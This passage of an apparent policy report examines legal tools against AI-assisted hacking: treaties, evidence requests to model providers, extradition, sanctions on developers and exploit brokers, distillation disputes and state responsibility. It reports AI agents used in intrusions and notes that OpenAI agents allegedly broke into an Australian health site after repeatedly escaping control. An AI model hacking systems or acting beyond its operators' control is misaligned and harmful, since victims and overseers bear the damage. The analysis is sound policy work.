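Propp and Kennedy-Mayo argue that the UN treaty would be much weaker without the United States, where companies store most of the data that foreign police want. That is true of cybercrime in general, but for attacks with DeepSeek or GLM, the useful logs are more likely to be in China. The treaty's value in those cases would depend on how often Beijing used the security exception.

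### The human-rights objections to the UN treaty

Many human-rights groups and technology companies distrust the UN treaty, partly because Russia proposed it. They object mainly to its scope. Panellists summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #202 The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* warned that governments might have to help prosecute acts that are legal in their own countries, because the treaty covers any "serious crime" as each state defines it. A country could set a five-year sentence for insulting its president and then ask another country for a critic's messages.

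Under the new UN treaty, a state may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The treaty's evidence rules are narrower than those of the Budapest Convention, which cover crimes of any seriousness. The Council of Europe judged the UN treaty to be largely consistent with the Budapest Convention, its own treaty.

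The objection is stronger when both governments are repressive. A state does not have to use its right to refuse, so one government could lawfully help another pursue a dissident. Governments can already do this without a treaty, but the treaty would give them a standard procedure and some legitimacy. It would also require every member to have powers to search for data and intercept communications, while leaving the safeguards largely to national law. Open Net Korea's *Calling on the Korean Government to Decline Accession* makes this objection about South Korea. However, its complaint that the country would need a new preservation law also applies to the Budapest Convention.

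The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* relays a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that governments could use the UN convention to force people with technical knowledge to break security systems. The Budapest Convention has long had a similar clause about making such people help with searches, and the difference is again mostly in which governments would use the power. Researchers who test systems also object to the UN convention because it acknowledges their work but does not clearly exempt them from prosecution.

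Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments have not agreed how outside groups may take part in meetings of the convention's members, and that one proposal would restrict mentions of particular countries. Such a rule would make it hard to report abuse. The UN will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol, which Propp sees as another chance for Russia to promote control of information. Russia failed to get its proposed offences of extremism and terrorism into the text during the original talks.

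### When the provider's government will not help

Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign police data stored in China without the government's approval, so DeepSeek could not lawfully hand over such data just because the police in Seoul wrote to ask for it. South Korea already has mutual legal assistance treaties with China and, separately, with Hong Kong. China might well cooperate under them if the hacker was robbing banks for personal gain. If the hacker worked for a Chinese agency, China could refuse on security grounds, and it would already have learned from the request what the investigators knew.

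Investigators can look for the same facts elsewhere. The suspected reseller of DeepSeek access could be in a more cooperative country. An American company may have records of the Grok sessions, and the server company in Hong Kong has records of its own. None of these can fully replace DeepSeek's logs, but a payment record may be enough to identify a person.

Japan has similar reasons to seek help. The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) reported on 9 October that attacks on nine South Korean banks and two megachurches were under investigation, and that hackers had also hit Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and Lawson in Japan. These attacks may not all have involved Artex, but eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reported that investigators found it on servers used against Japanese companies,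 and that eight firms disclosed breaches.

Police in the two countries could compare server addresses and payment records, and they have a bilateral treaty for exchanging evidence. The published accounts describe no joint investigation, arrests or Chinese assistance, but police seldom announce pending requests, so they may be cooperating out of public view. *AI-powered attacks on Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* (Park, 2026) describes a possible connection between the bank attacks and a Chinese group that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. That lead would be hard to pursue without China's help.

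### When no provider has a record

If the operator ran an open-weight model on a computer at home, investigators cannot use a treaty to get the prompts from a company, because no company ever had them. The site that distributed the weights may have a download log, but a popular model has so many downloaders that the log could help confirm a suspect but would rarely identify one.

The police then need the operator's computer. The operator's home government can search for it, or officers elsewhere can seize a laptop when its owner travels. The Budapest Convention lets police look at publicly available data in another country without that country's permission. That could cover the open folders in which CrowdStrike found the attacker's session histories, although a defence lawyer might argue that a folder exposed by mistake is not publicly available.

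### Extradition

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect to another country for trial. It usually requires dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, even if they name the offence differently. Hacking a bank easily meets this test, whether or not the hacker used an AI model, but publishing an agent framework may not. Britain could charge a tool's author under its law on supplying hacking tools, but the United States has no general offence of that kind and might refuse to surrender the author without evidence that they had helped a particular hacker.

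Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. China is one of them, so South Korea would not get a Chinese suspect from Guangdong despite having an extradition treaty with Beijing. Under the Budapest Convention, a state that refuses for this reason must submit the case to its own prosecutors if asked. China has no such duty under that treaty, though South Korea could send it the file and hope for a trial there.

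Prosecutors can also wait for a suspect to travel. They circulate a request for arrest through Interpol, and if the suspect enters a country that will act on it, the police there make a provisional arrest. The prosecutors must then send the full extradition papers within a set period, often 40 to 60 days, and a local court checks them. Contractors can be arrested this way too. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for a Chinese state security bureau while employed by a private company. The method works best while the charges are secret, because prosecutors who publish an indictment to expose a contractor also warn its staff not to travel.

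As far as the public record shows, the successful arrests of 2026 did not involve foreign AI models, but they show how the procedure works. Peter Stokes, the alleged Scattered Spider member whom Finland sent to the United States, is a citizen of the United States and Estonia. Finland therefore had no citizen of its own to protect, and the process took less than three months. It can take far longer, as with two Nigerians Uren mentions, whom police arrested in 2023 over sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) and who reached the United States only in 2026.

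Extradition is also unnecessary when the suspect's own country is willing to try them. In July, a British court sentenced two Scattered Spider members, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each for breaking into the network of London's transport authority.

Germany, the United States and Indonesia cooperated against the phishing service Kratos without a cybercrime treaty that bound all three. Kratos supplied criminals with what they needed to steal log-in details. Uren reports that German and American authorities took it down and disrupted 200 servers, while Indonesia arrested its developer. Indonesia does not belong to the Budapest Convention, and it signed the UN treaty only in September (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*), about two months after news of the arrest.

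## Sanctions on hackers, suppliers and model developers

Governments can impose sanctions without an arrest or help from the hacker's own government. Officials can designate a person or company, which means adding it to a public list, without a court hearing first. Everyone under their jurisdiction must then stop dealing with it. The target can later ask officials to reverse the decision or challenge it in court, but its assets normally stay frozen in the meantime.

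If the US Treasury designates a hacking contractor in Chengdu, American banks must freeze any money they hold for the contractor, which still owns the money but cannot move it. American companies can no longer pay the contractor, sell it servers or buy its services. The freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons together own a stake of at least 50%, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Treasury can fine American companies that break these rules unknowingly, so banks check their customers against the sanctions list and tend to refuse doubtful ones.

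The sanctions also affect foreign companies. Two foreign companies that trade in dollars usually pay each other through an American bank, which must stop the payment if either company is on the list. A foreign supplier that supports the contractor can be added to the list too. But if a Chinese ministry pays the contractor in yuan and the contractor owns nothing abroad, the sanctions may have little effect on it.

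### American, European and British cyber sanctions

The United States sanctions hackers mainly under Executive Order 13694, which Barack Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents amended. It covers hacking from abroad that significantly threatens the country's security, foreign policy or economy and has one of several listed aims or effects, such as disrupting critical infrastructure or stealing trade secrets for profit. It also covers anyone who provides financial, material or technological support for such hacking. In June 2025 Donald Trump's Executive Order 14306 limited these sanctions to foreign persons.

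The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), in force since 5 January 2023, covers only trade secret theft. If the president finds that a foreign company knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties or formally waive them.

| Regime | What the target must have done | What officials need |
|---|---|---|
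| US cyber order | Taken part in seriously threatening hacking, or supported it | A record on which a court would find the decision reasonable |
| PAIPA | Knowingly stolen or benefited from American trade secrets, or significantly supported the theft | The same, plus proof of a trade secret and a serious threat to the United States |
| EU | Carried out, attempted or supported a cyberattack from outside the EU with a significant effect | A solid factual basis and the agreement of all member states |
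| Britain | Taken part in harmful hacking, or supplied technology that could contribute to it | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement |

The Treasury can rely on classified evidence that the target never sees. EU sanctions are the hardest to agree on because a single member government can veto a listing. The EU first used its cyber sanctions regime in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea.

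### Matrix and the market for hacking tools

In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and his St Petersburg company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero. Matrix buys and resells zero-day exploits, which are methods of attacking software flaws that have no fix yet. It offered rewards for exploits against American-made software, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, and advertised that it sold to the Russian government, among other customers.

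The case began with Peter Williams, an Australian employee of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploits meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to Matrix for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that he had already pleaded guilty by the time of the sanctions. Officials therefore had the seller's confession, and they did not have to work out who controlled the buyer, because Zelenyuk was its director and sole owner.

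The Treasury used the cyber order to list Zelenyuk, Matrix, a second company of his in the United Arab Emirates, three other people and a company linked to one of them. At the same time, the State Department listed Zelenyuk and his two companies under PAIPA, the first use of that law. *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, sets out five PAIPA penalties for each company, which freeze its property and restrict its loans, currency dealings, bank transfers and investment. The State Department thinks Zelenyuk set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks, so listing Matrix alone would have left him an obvious way to evade the new ones.

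Officials did not have to identify anyone harmed by the stolen tools; the Treasury said only that Matrix had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user". But the theft was itself grounds for sanctioning Matrix, which had bought the stolen tools. This limits the case's use as a model for sanctioning other toolmakers, such as the seller of ARTEX PRO, the paid version of Artex. Nobody has accused the makers of Artex of stealing it, so the Treasury would have to use the support clause instead and show that the seller had supplied someone whose hacking threatened the United States. Sales records might prove that. The case against Li Puhua, who gave the code away, would be weaker, and Li has already stopped publishing it.

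Sanctions probably hurt a broker more than an intelligence service, because a broker needs strangers to do business with it. A researcher in Spain who sells Matrix a newly discovered flaw now risks losing a bank account or being sanctioned too. Published accounts do not show whether Matrix is buying fewer exploits.

### Chinese contractors

The Treasury has used the cyber order against several Chinese hacking companies. In January 2025 it designated Integrity Technology Group, about four months after the FBI took over Integrity's botnet. The same month it designated Sichuan Juxinhe, which it tied to Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telecommunications networks. Britain sanctioned Integrity and i-Soon in December 2025.

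The governments accused the listed companies of taking part in the hacking or running the infrastructure for it, so the listings did not need an elaborate argument that the companies had supported it. Tracing an intrusion to a registered company was harder. Once investigators have done that, sanctions can follow much sooner than an arrest.

### Could a developer be listed because hackers use its model?

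Suppose the U.S. Treasury wanted to designate DeepSeek because the FBI found its models more often than any others in attackers' copies of Artex. The wording on support is broad enough to cover a model, and the government has used similar wording against commercial suppliers under other sanctions programmes. The Treasury listed Mustad Limited for giving "financial, material, technological or other support" to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) reproduces an announcement of sanctions on Chinese companies whose satellite images helped Iran strike American forces. Images are only information, like the text a model produces, but those companies were helping a particular military, whereas DeepSeek offers its weights to everyone.

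The cyber order does not require a supporter to have known about the hacking. PAIPA does, but it would rarely apply, since an attack on a bank is not usually a theft of American trade secrets. Knowledge would still matter because a court would more readily accept a listing if DeepSeek had kept serving a customer after police reported the account. When hackers use downloaded weights, DeepSeek has no account to close, so a warning could affect only its next release.

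The link to a particular intrusion is the weakest part of the argument. The order covers support for hacking that meets its conditions or for someone already on the list, so a model's popularity with hackers is not enough. Vapor Panda's intrusions offer the strongest case of those recorded, because the group reportedly used DeepSeek and the Treasury could argue that attacks on foreign ministries threaten American foreign policy. The Treasury would still have to show that DeepSeek's model contributed to those attacks.

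A government should also consider that the same argument could apply to its allies' companies. Claude carried out most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a British official who read "technology that could contribute" literally could add Anthropic to the sanctions list. A sensible rule would need a further condition, such as the developer refusing to act on reports of abuse. DeepSeek has not been reported to have acted against the operator in Zhuhai, but that would be weak evidence that it refused to.

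A model developer's direct dealings with the Chinese state would be a better ground for sanctions, because the case would not depend on what anonymous downloaders did with the model. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) describes a proposed trade listing on that basis.

### The complaint about distillation

American officials have mostly complained instead that Chinese companies secretly distill competitors' models, against the competitors' terms of use. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers often do this with their own models.

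In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. This helps explain why Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search for distillation to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

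Chan was commenting on an April 2026 White House memo in SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. In the memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to look for ways to punish them. That week the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a bill against the practice, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) says the bill would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions on them.

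The threats became more specific in July. Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reports.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The advisory dates DeepSeek's organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to late 2024. It says that Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the agencies' cautious claim that the Chinese state was "likely" aware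 of the campaigns. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the state directed them.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the April claims groundless, and the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's development of AI.

Some American experts also doubt that distillation explains as much as officials think. The advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Dean Ball works for OpenAI, one of the companies with a grievance, but he did not think distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks its effect is overstated and shrinking.

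More recent evidence suggests that distillation matters to some extent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous source saying that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on a model it already had. Distillation may save a company months of work, but it may not account for most of what the company's models can do.

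Distillation is only indirectly connected with hacking. Just Security argues that a distilled model can keep the original's abilities but lose its guardrails. But users can strip the guardrails from any open-weight model, regardless of how its developer trained it. DeepSeek's model would probably have been about as useful to the attacker of the South Korean banks if DeepSeek had built the guardrails itself.

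Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* describes how distillers reach American models through resellers that hide who the customer is. CrowdStrike thinks the South Korean attacker probably bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller too. Just Security proposes sanctions on the services that run networks of fraudulent accounts. For a government mainly worried about hacking, these services seem a better target than the model developers, but only if they also serve hackers, which nobody has shown.

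### What the United States has imposed

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no sanctions for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. The measures that followed were taken for other reasons.

On 19 October the State Department used PAIPA against five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They were his start-up, the investment company MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. MiraclePlus had given the start-up its first funding in return for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The government can therefore use PAIPA against investors as well as the people who steal trade secrets. Ding's case was much simpler than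 a distillation case because he had copied confidential files. It is unsettled whether answers that a company sells to its customers can be trade secrets, so Just Security advises against relying on PAIPA for distillation. It says the existing cyber order might cover distillation, but it would prefer a new order written for the purpose.

On 24 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

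A government may decline to list a company for diplomatic reasons even when it has evidence against it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China can retaliate, above all by restricting exports of the minerals that American industry needs. After the October sanctions, its commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

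### What the Entity List leaves alone

The Entity List is easier to use than blocking sanctions. Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy, or is likely to. But the list controls only what people send to the company, so an American bank can download a listed company's model without a licence.

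| An American company wants to | If the developer is on the Entity List | If the developer is under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sell it advanced chips | Needs a licence | Forbidden |
| Pay for its hosted model | Generally allowed | Forbidden |
| Buy its shares | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Download its free weights | Allowed | Unsettled |

One exception concerns hosted models. An engineer who pasted controlled chip designs into a listed company's chatbot could be exporting them.

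Zhipu's case shows that listing a developer may have little effect on the people who use its models. Commerce listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Nineteen months later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and the attacker in South Korea was using it by October. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but it gave hackers no reason to avoid the model.

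Companies can also work around the list. Just Security cites research by the risk consultancy Kharon showing that listed Chinese technology companies set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule to cover companies at least half-owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Can a government block weights that anyone can copy?

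The last row of the table is unsettled partly because sanctions law exempts information. The cyber order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Congress later barred presidents from using the law to stop the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, so Americans can buy a book from a sanctioned country. In 2020 federal judges relied on the exemption when they halted the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

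Published weights could reasonably qualify for the same protection because they are a finished file that anyone can download and study. The government could respond that weights perform tasks, as a machine does, while the law's examples include films, photographs and news feeds. The case for a hosted model is weaker because the Treasury exempts only material that already exists, and a hosted model generates its answer after the customer asks.

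The closest precedent on property is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which a federal appeals court decided in November 2024. It concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency from different users so that outsiders could not trace it. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. The service ran on small programs stored on a blockchain, and its developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove some of them.

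Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury and won. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own the programs at issue because nobody could stop others from using them. IEEPA therefore gave the Treasury no power to block them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025 but left one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on it.

Like those programs, downloaded weights cannot be altered or withdrawn by their developer. But the developer may still hold copyright in the weights and attach a licence to them, which could count as an interest in property. Each copy is also stored on a disk that somebody owns. The decision binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so judges elsewhere could rule differently. It also does not protect the developer itself, which is a company with staff, customers and bank accounts.

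Even a government that won this argument would gain little against hackers. American download sites would remove the weights and American cloud companies would stop running them, but an operator in Guangdong could keep an existing copy or get another from a Chinese site. Lawful users would lose the most, including defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Zhipu model to investigate a break-in at the company.

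### Do cyber sanctions change behaviour?

The evidence on Chinese contractors is discouraging. Twenty-one months after the Treasury designated Integrity, agencies from seven countries accused it of enabling hackers again. Salt Typhoon was still active in late 2026, when Microsoft found it using Artex. The hackers might have done more without the sanctions, but nobody has found a way to measure that.

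Sanctions have had clearer effects on criminals who depend on payments from victims. The Treasury sanctioned the Russian ransomware gang Evil Corp in December 2019, which made it illegal for American victims to pay the gang. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp had switched to other groups' ransomware, probably so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. The sanctions made some extra work for the hackers but did not stop them.

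Deposits to the cryptocurrency mixing service Tornado Cash fell by about two-thirds in the month after the Treasury sanctioned it, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. North Korean hackers moved to another mixing service, Sinbad, which the Treasury sanctioned in 2023.

Sanctions that block payments put little pressure on a spy who steals diplomatic papers, because the spy does not need the victim to pay. The same sanctions may put pressure on businesses that sell hackers tools or access to models, since those businesses need customers and a way to take payment.

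Model developers have more to lose than contractors because they want foreign customers and investors. A threat of sanctions might persuade a developer to close accounts that police report, or to test its next model more carefully before release. But the developer would need to know what it had to do to avoid being sanctioned. American threats so far have been about distillation, so a Chinese developer could comply fully and still release a model that refuses no hacking task.

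## State responsibility, countermeasures and counter-hacking

Charges and sanctions target people and companies, but a victim's government may also want to hold another state responsible. If it can, it has a claim under international law. If the other state ignores that claim, the government may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. It can instead hack the hackers without making a claim against another state.

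The usual legal test comes from the articles on state responsibility completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. A state is responsible for an intrusion if the intrusion counts as the state's own conduct and breaks an obligation it owed. The victim does not have to prove intent unless the broken rule requires it, so it matters less than in a criminal trial if an AI agent chose the target.

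### When hacking counts as a state's own act

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when their staff exceed their orders. If an officer of China's Ministry of State Security tells an agent to look for vulnerable systems and the agent breaks into a hospital that nobody had picked, the intrusion is still China's act.

A state is also responsible for private bodies that its law empowers to exercise government authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Few hacking contractors have such powers, so the state's responsibility for them normally depends on whether they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

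The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for their abuses, because nobody had proved that American officials controlled the operations in which these occurred. A contractor's general business relationship with a ministry is therefore not enough to make the state responsible for the contractor's hacking.

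The Chinese contractor i-Soon allegedly worked in two ways that the law treats differently. If a police bureau ordered it to break into a particular inbox, the intrusion was China's act. If i-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards, the intrusion probably was not China's act, even if the bureau then bought the emails. A state can become responsible for someone else's act by openly adopting it, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in 1979, but buying stolen emails in secret would hardly count.

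### Which rule did the intrusion break?

Most of the recorded intrusions were thefts of information, and international law has no general ban on peacetime spying because too many governments do it. After hackers took the personnel records of millions of American officials in 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". A foreign spy still breaks the victim's domestic law, so prosecutors can file charges. The treaty on diplomatic relations does protect embassies' archives and correspondence, so Vapor Panda's attacks on foreign ministries might have broken it if the group took an embassy's messages.

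Every government accepts the rule of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other in matters each may decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Changing a vote count would break the rule, but copying the details of 67,000 bank customers would not, because it forces no choice on anyone.

Governments disagree about whether a state can break international law by violating another's sovereignty without coercing it. France and the Netherlands say it can. Britain sees sovereignty as a principle behind other rules rather than a separate rule that hacking can break. The United States has avoided a clear answer, presumably because a strict rule would also restrict American operations abroad.

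France and Britain could judge the attack on the US Agriculture Department differently. If a Chinese agency did interrupt the systems for paying farmers, it interfered with a basic function of government. France could call that a violation of sovereignty, but Britain would have to find coercion, and nobody has reported a demand.

### Is the state where the model was built responsible?

Politicians and commentators sometimes blame China for attacks because the hackers used Chinese models. Applied to the South Korean banks, the argument needs four premises:

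1. The attacker used a model built in China.
2. The developer acted for the Chinese state when it released the model.
3. Whoever releases a model answers for what its users do with it.
4. The attack broke a rule that binds China.

The evidence for the use of a Chinese model is good in this case, though not in many others.

The argument then requires attributing the developer's conduct to China, which is difficult. DeepSeek is a private company, and a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it regulates, subsidises or even owns the company. South Korea would need evidence that Chinese officials directed the release. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, but that shows only that officials could have ordered the release.

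Even if a ministry had ordered the release of a model's weights, an attacker who used the model would still not be acting for the ministry. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that arming the contras was itself unlawful. By the same reasoning, a state might break the law by building a hacking model for one group and telling that group whom to attack, but this is very different from publishing weights for everyone.

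Releasing a model cannot be enough to make the developer's home state responsible for hacking done with it. Otherwise, the United States would be responsible for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Chinese state hackers used Claude.

The attack also did not clearly break a rule that binds China. If the attacker was a private criminal, the theft broke South Korean law but not the rules on intervention and sovereignty, which apply to states.

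When a contractor hacks on a ministry's order, only the last of these difficulties remains, because the ministry chose the intrusion itself. The table compares the cases, assuming that investigators have proved the facts, which is usually the hardest part.

| What happened | Is the intrusion China's act? | Could China answer for anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal outside China downloads a Chinese model and attacks with it | No | Very unlikely |
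| A criminal in Guangdong attacks through DeepSeek's servers | No | Perhaps, if China knew and did nothing |
| A contractor hacks for itself and later sells the results to a ministry | Probably not | Perhaps, if China knew and did nothing |
| A contractor breaks in on a ministry's order | Yes | No need to ask |
| A Chinese intelligence officer breaks in with an American model | Yes | No need to ask |

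### What due diligence would require

The "perhaps" in the table refers to due diligence, a state's disputed duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. It goes back to a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, although it did not find that Albania had laid them.

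Finland, France, Japan and the Netherlands think the duty applies to hacking. Britain and the United States have not accepted it as a binding rule for cyberspace. A UN expert group that included both countries, as well as China and Russia, endorsed a similar commitment in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm.

Where the duty applies, whether a state has breached it depends on what the state knew and what it could have done. Beijing certainly knows that Chinese models are popular with hackers, but that does not mean it knows of a particular attack. South Korea could inform the Chinese government of one by sending it the server addresses, the Telegram username and whatever information it has on the DeepSeek account. China could then send police to question the suspect and order DeepSeek to close the account. It could not recall the published weights, but the duty requires only reasonable effort,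 so a state that investigates in good faith and fails has not breached it.

If the attacker turns out to be in Guangdong, South Korea's best claim would therefore be that China failed to act against that person after a specific warning. The claim would be just as strong if the attacker had used a US model such as Grok.

Australia might have a better case of this sort against the United States. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health website, the company is easy to find, and American authorities have the means to restrain it. California alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents at least 80 times, so Washington would struggle to deny that it knew of the danger. It is less clear whether it knew enough about the risk to Australia. The United States is reluctant to accept the duty, perhaps partly because it could face claims like this one and because hackers of every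 nationality rent American servers.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

The simplest response to a state is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. For example, Albania cut off diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022 over an attack on Albanian government systems, and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Retorsion is the natural choice when the evidence is decent but incomplete, because a government that uses it against the wrong state will be embarrassed but won't have broken the law.

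A countermeasure is an act that would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first. Suppose investigators prove that a ministry in country A ordered a contractor to disable the network of the hospital in country E, and the attack is still going on. Under the ILC's articles, E must first demand that A stop and make good the damage. E should also announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. Britain goes further and says it does not always have to give notice, because a warning could expose its methods or give the other side time to prepare.

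If A refuses, E could suspend the treaty rights of A's airlines to land in E, or disable the servers the contractor is using. The response has to be proportionate to the injury, so E could not shut down A's banking system over one hospital. The response also cannot use force or violate basic human rights. It should be reversible as far as possible, which favours disconnecting a server over wiping it. E has to stop once A complies, because countermeasures exist to make a state obey the law, not to punish it.

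An agent can take over a network within hours, so the intrusion will probably be over before E has finished making its demand to A. E can still take countermeasures to obtain the compensation that A owes for the damage. Countermeasures are therefore of little use for interrupting a fast intrusion, but they can put pressure on its sponsor.

Countermeasures are also lawful only against the responsible state. If the contractor rented its server in country D, E might violate D's sovereignty by disabling it, and A's responsibility would not excuse that. E would need D's consent, or a claim that D itself had failed in due diligence. A government that accepts due diligence as an obligation may therefore be able to take countermeasures against more states, but it may also face them itself. A government that, like Britain, does not treat sovereignty as a binding rule in itself may not need an excuse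 for disabling the server, but it will find it harder to complain when another state disables a server on its territory.

Small countries may lack the means to respond to hacking on their own. Estonia has argued that allies may take countermeasures on a victim state's behalf. France rejected the idea in 2019, and the International Law Commission left the question open.

### When would an intrusion justify self-defence?

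The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an "armed attack". Most governments accept that hacking could qualify if its scale and effects resembled those of a serious military attack, such as opening a dam and killing many people. All the intrusions described so far fall far short of that threshold.

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could change this. The effects of past cyberattacks were mostly temporary. Russia's 2022 attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy, for example, did limited damage, and Ukraine soon recovered. The paper says this is largely because human teams can develop only so many targets and run only so many campaigns. It proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. In a hypothetical case, if AI agents disable 30 systems a day and the victim can restore 20, 100 systems are out of action after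 ten days, even though each one is repairable. If the agents disable only 15 a day, the victim keeps up.

The comparison is useful, but the recorded cases do not yet show sustained damage of this kind. ConnectWise began restoring its services four days after shutting them down, and Artex's users have mostly stolen data or access. For now, a government that responded to an AI-run theft with missiles would almost certainly be breaking the law. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security products or build hacking agents.

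### The 2015 understanding and the current talks

Governments can also agree to limit hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline. The United States had been preparing sanctions, which presumably helped bring about the agreement. The agreement was not a treaty and did not cover ordinary espionage.

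It is unclear whether the understanding reduced Chinese hacking. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement, and Xi was also reorganising the military units that did much of the hacking. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security with stealing business secrets. The understanding would not cover most of the recent cases anyway, because they involved foreign ministries' papers and bank customers' details rather than trade secrets stolen to help a competitor.

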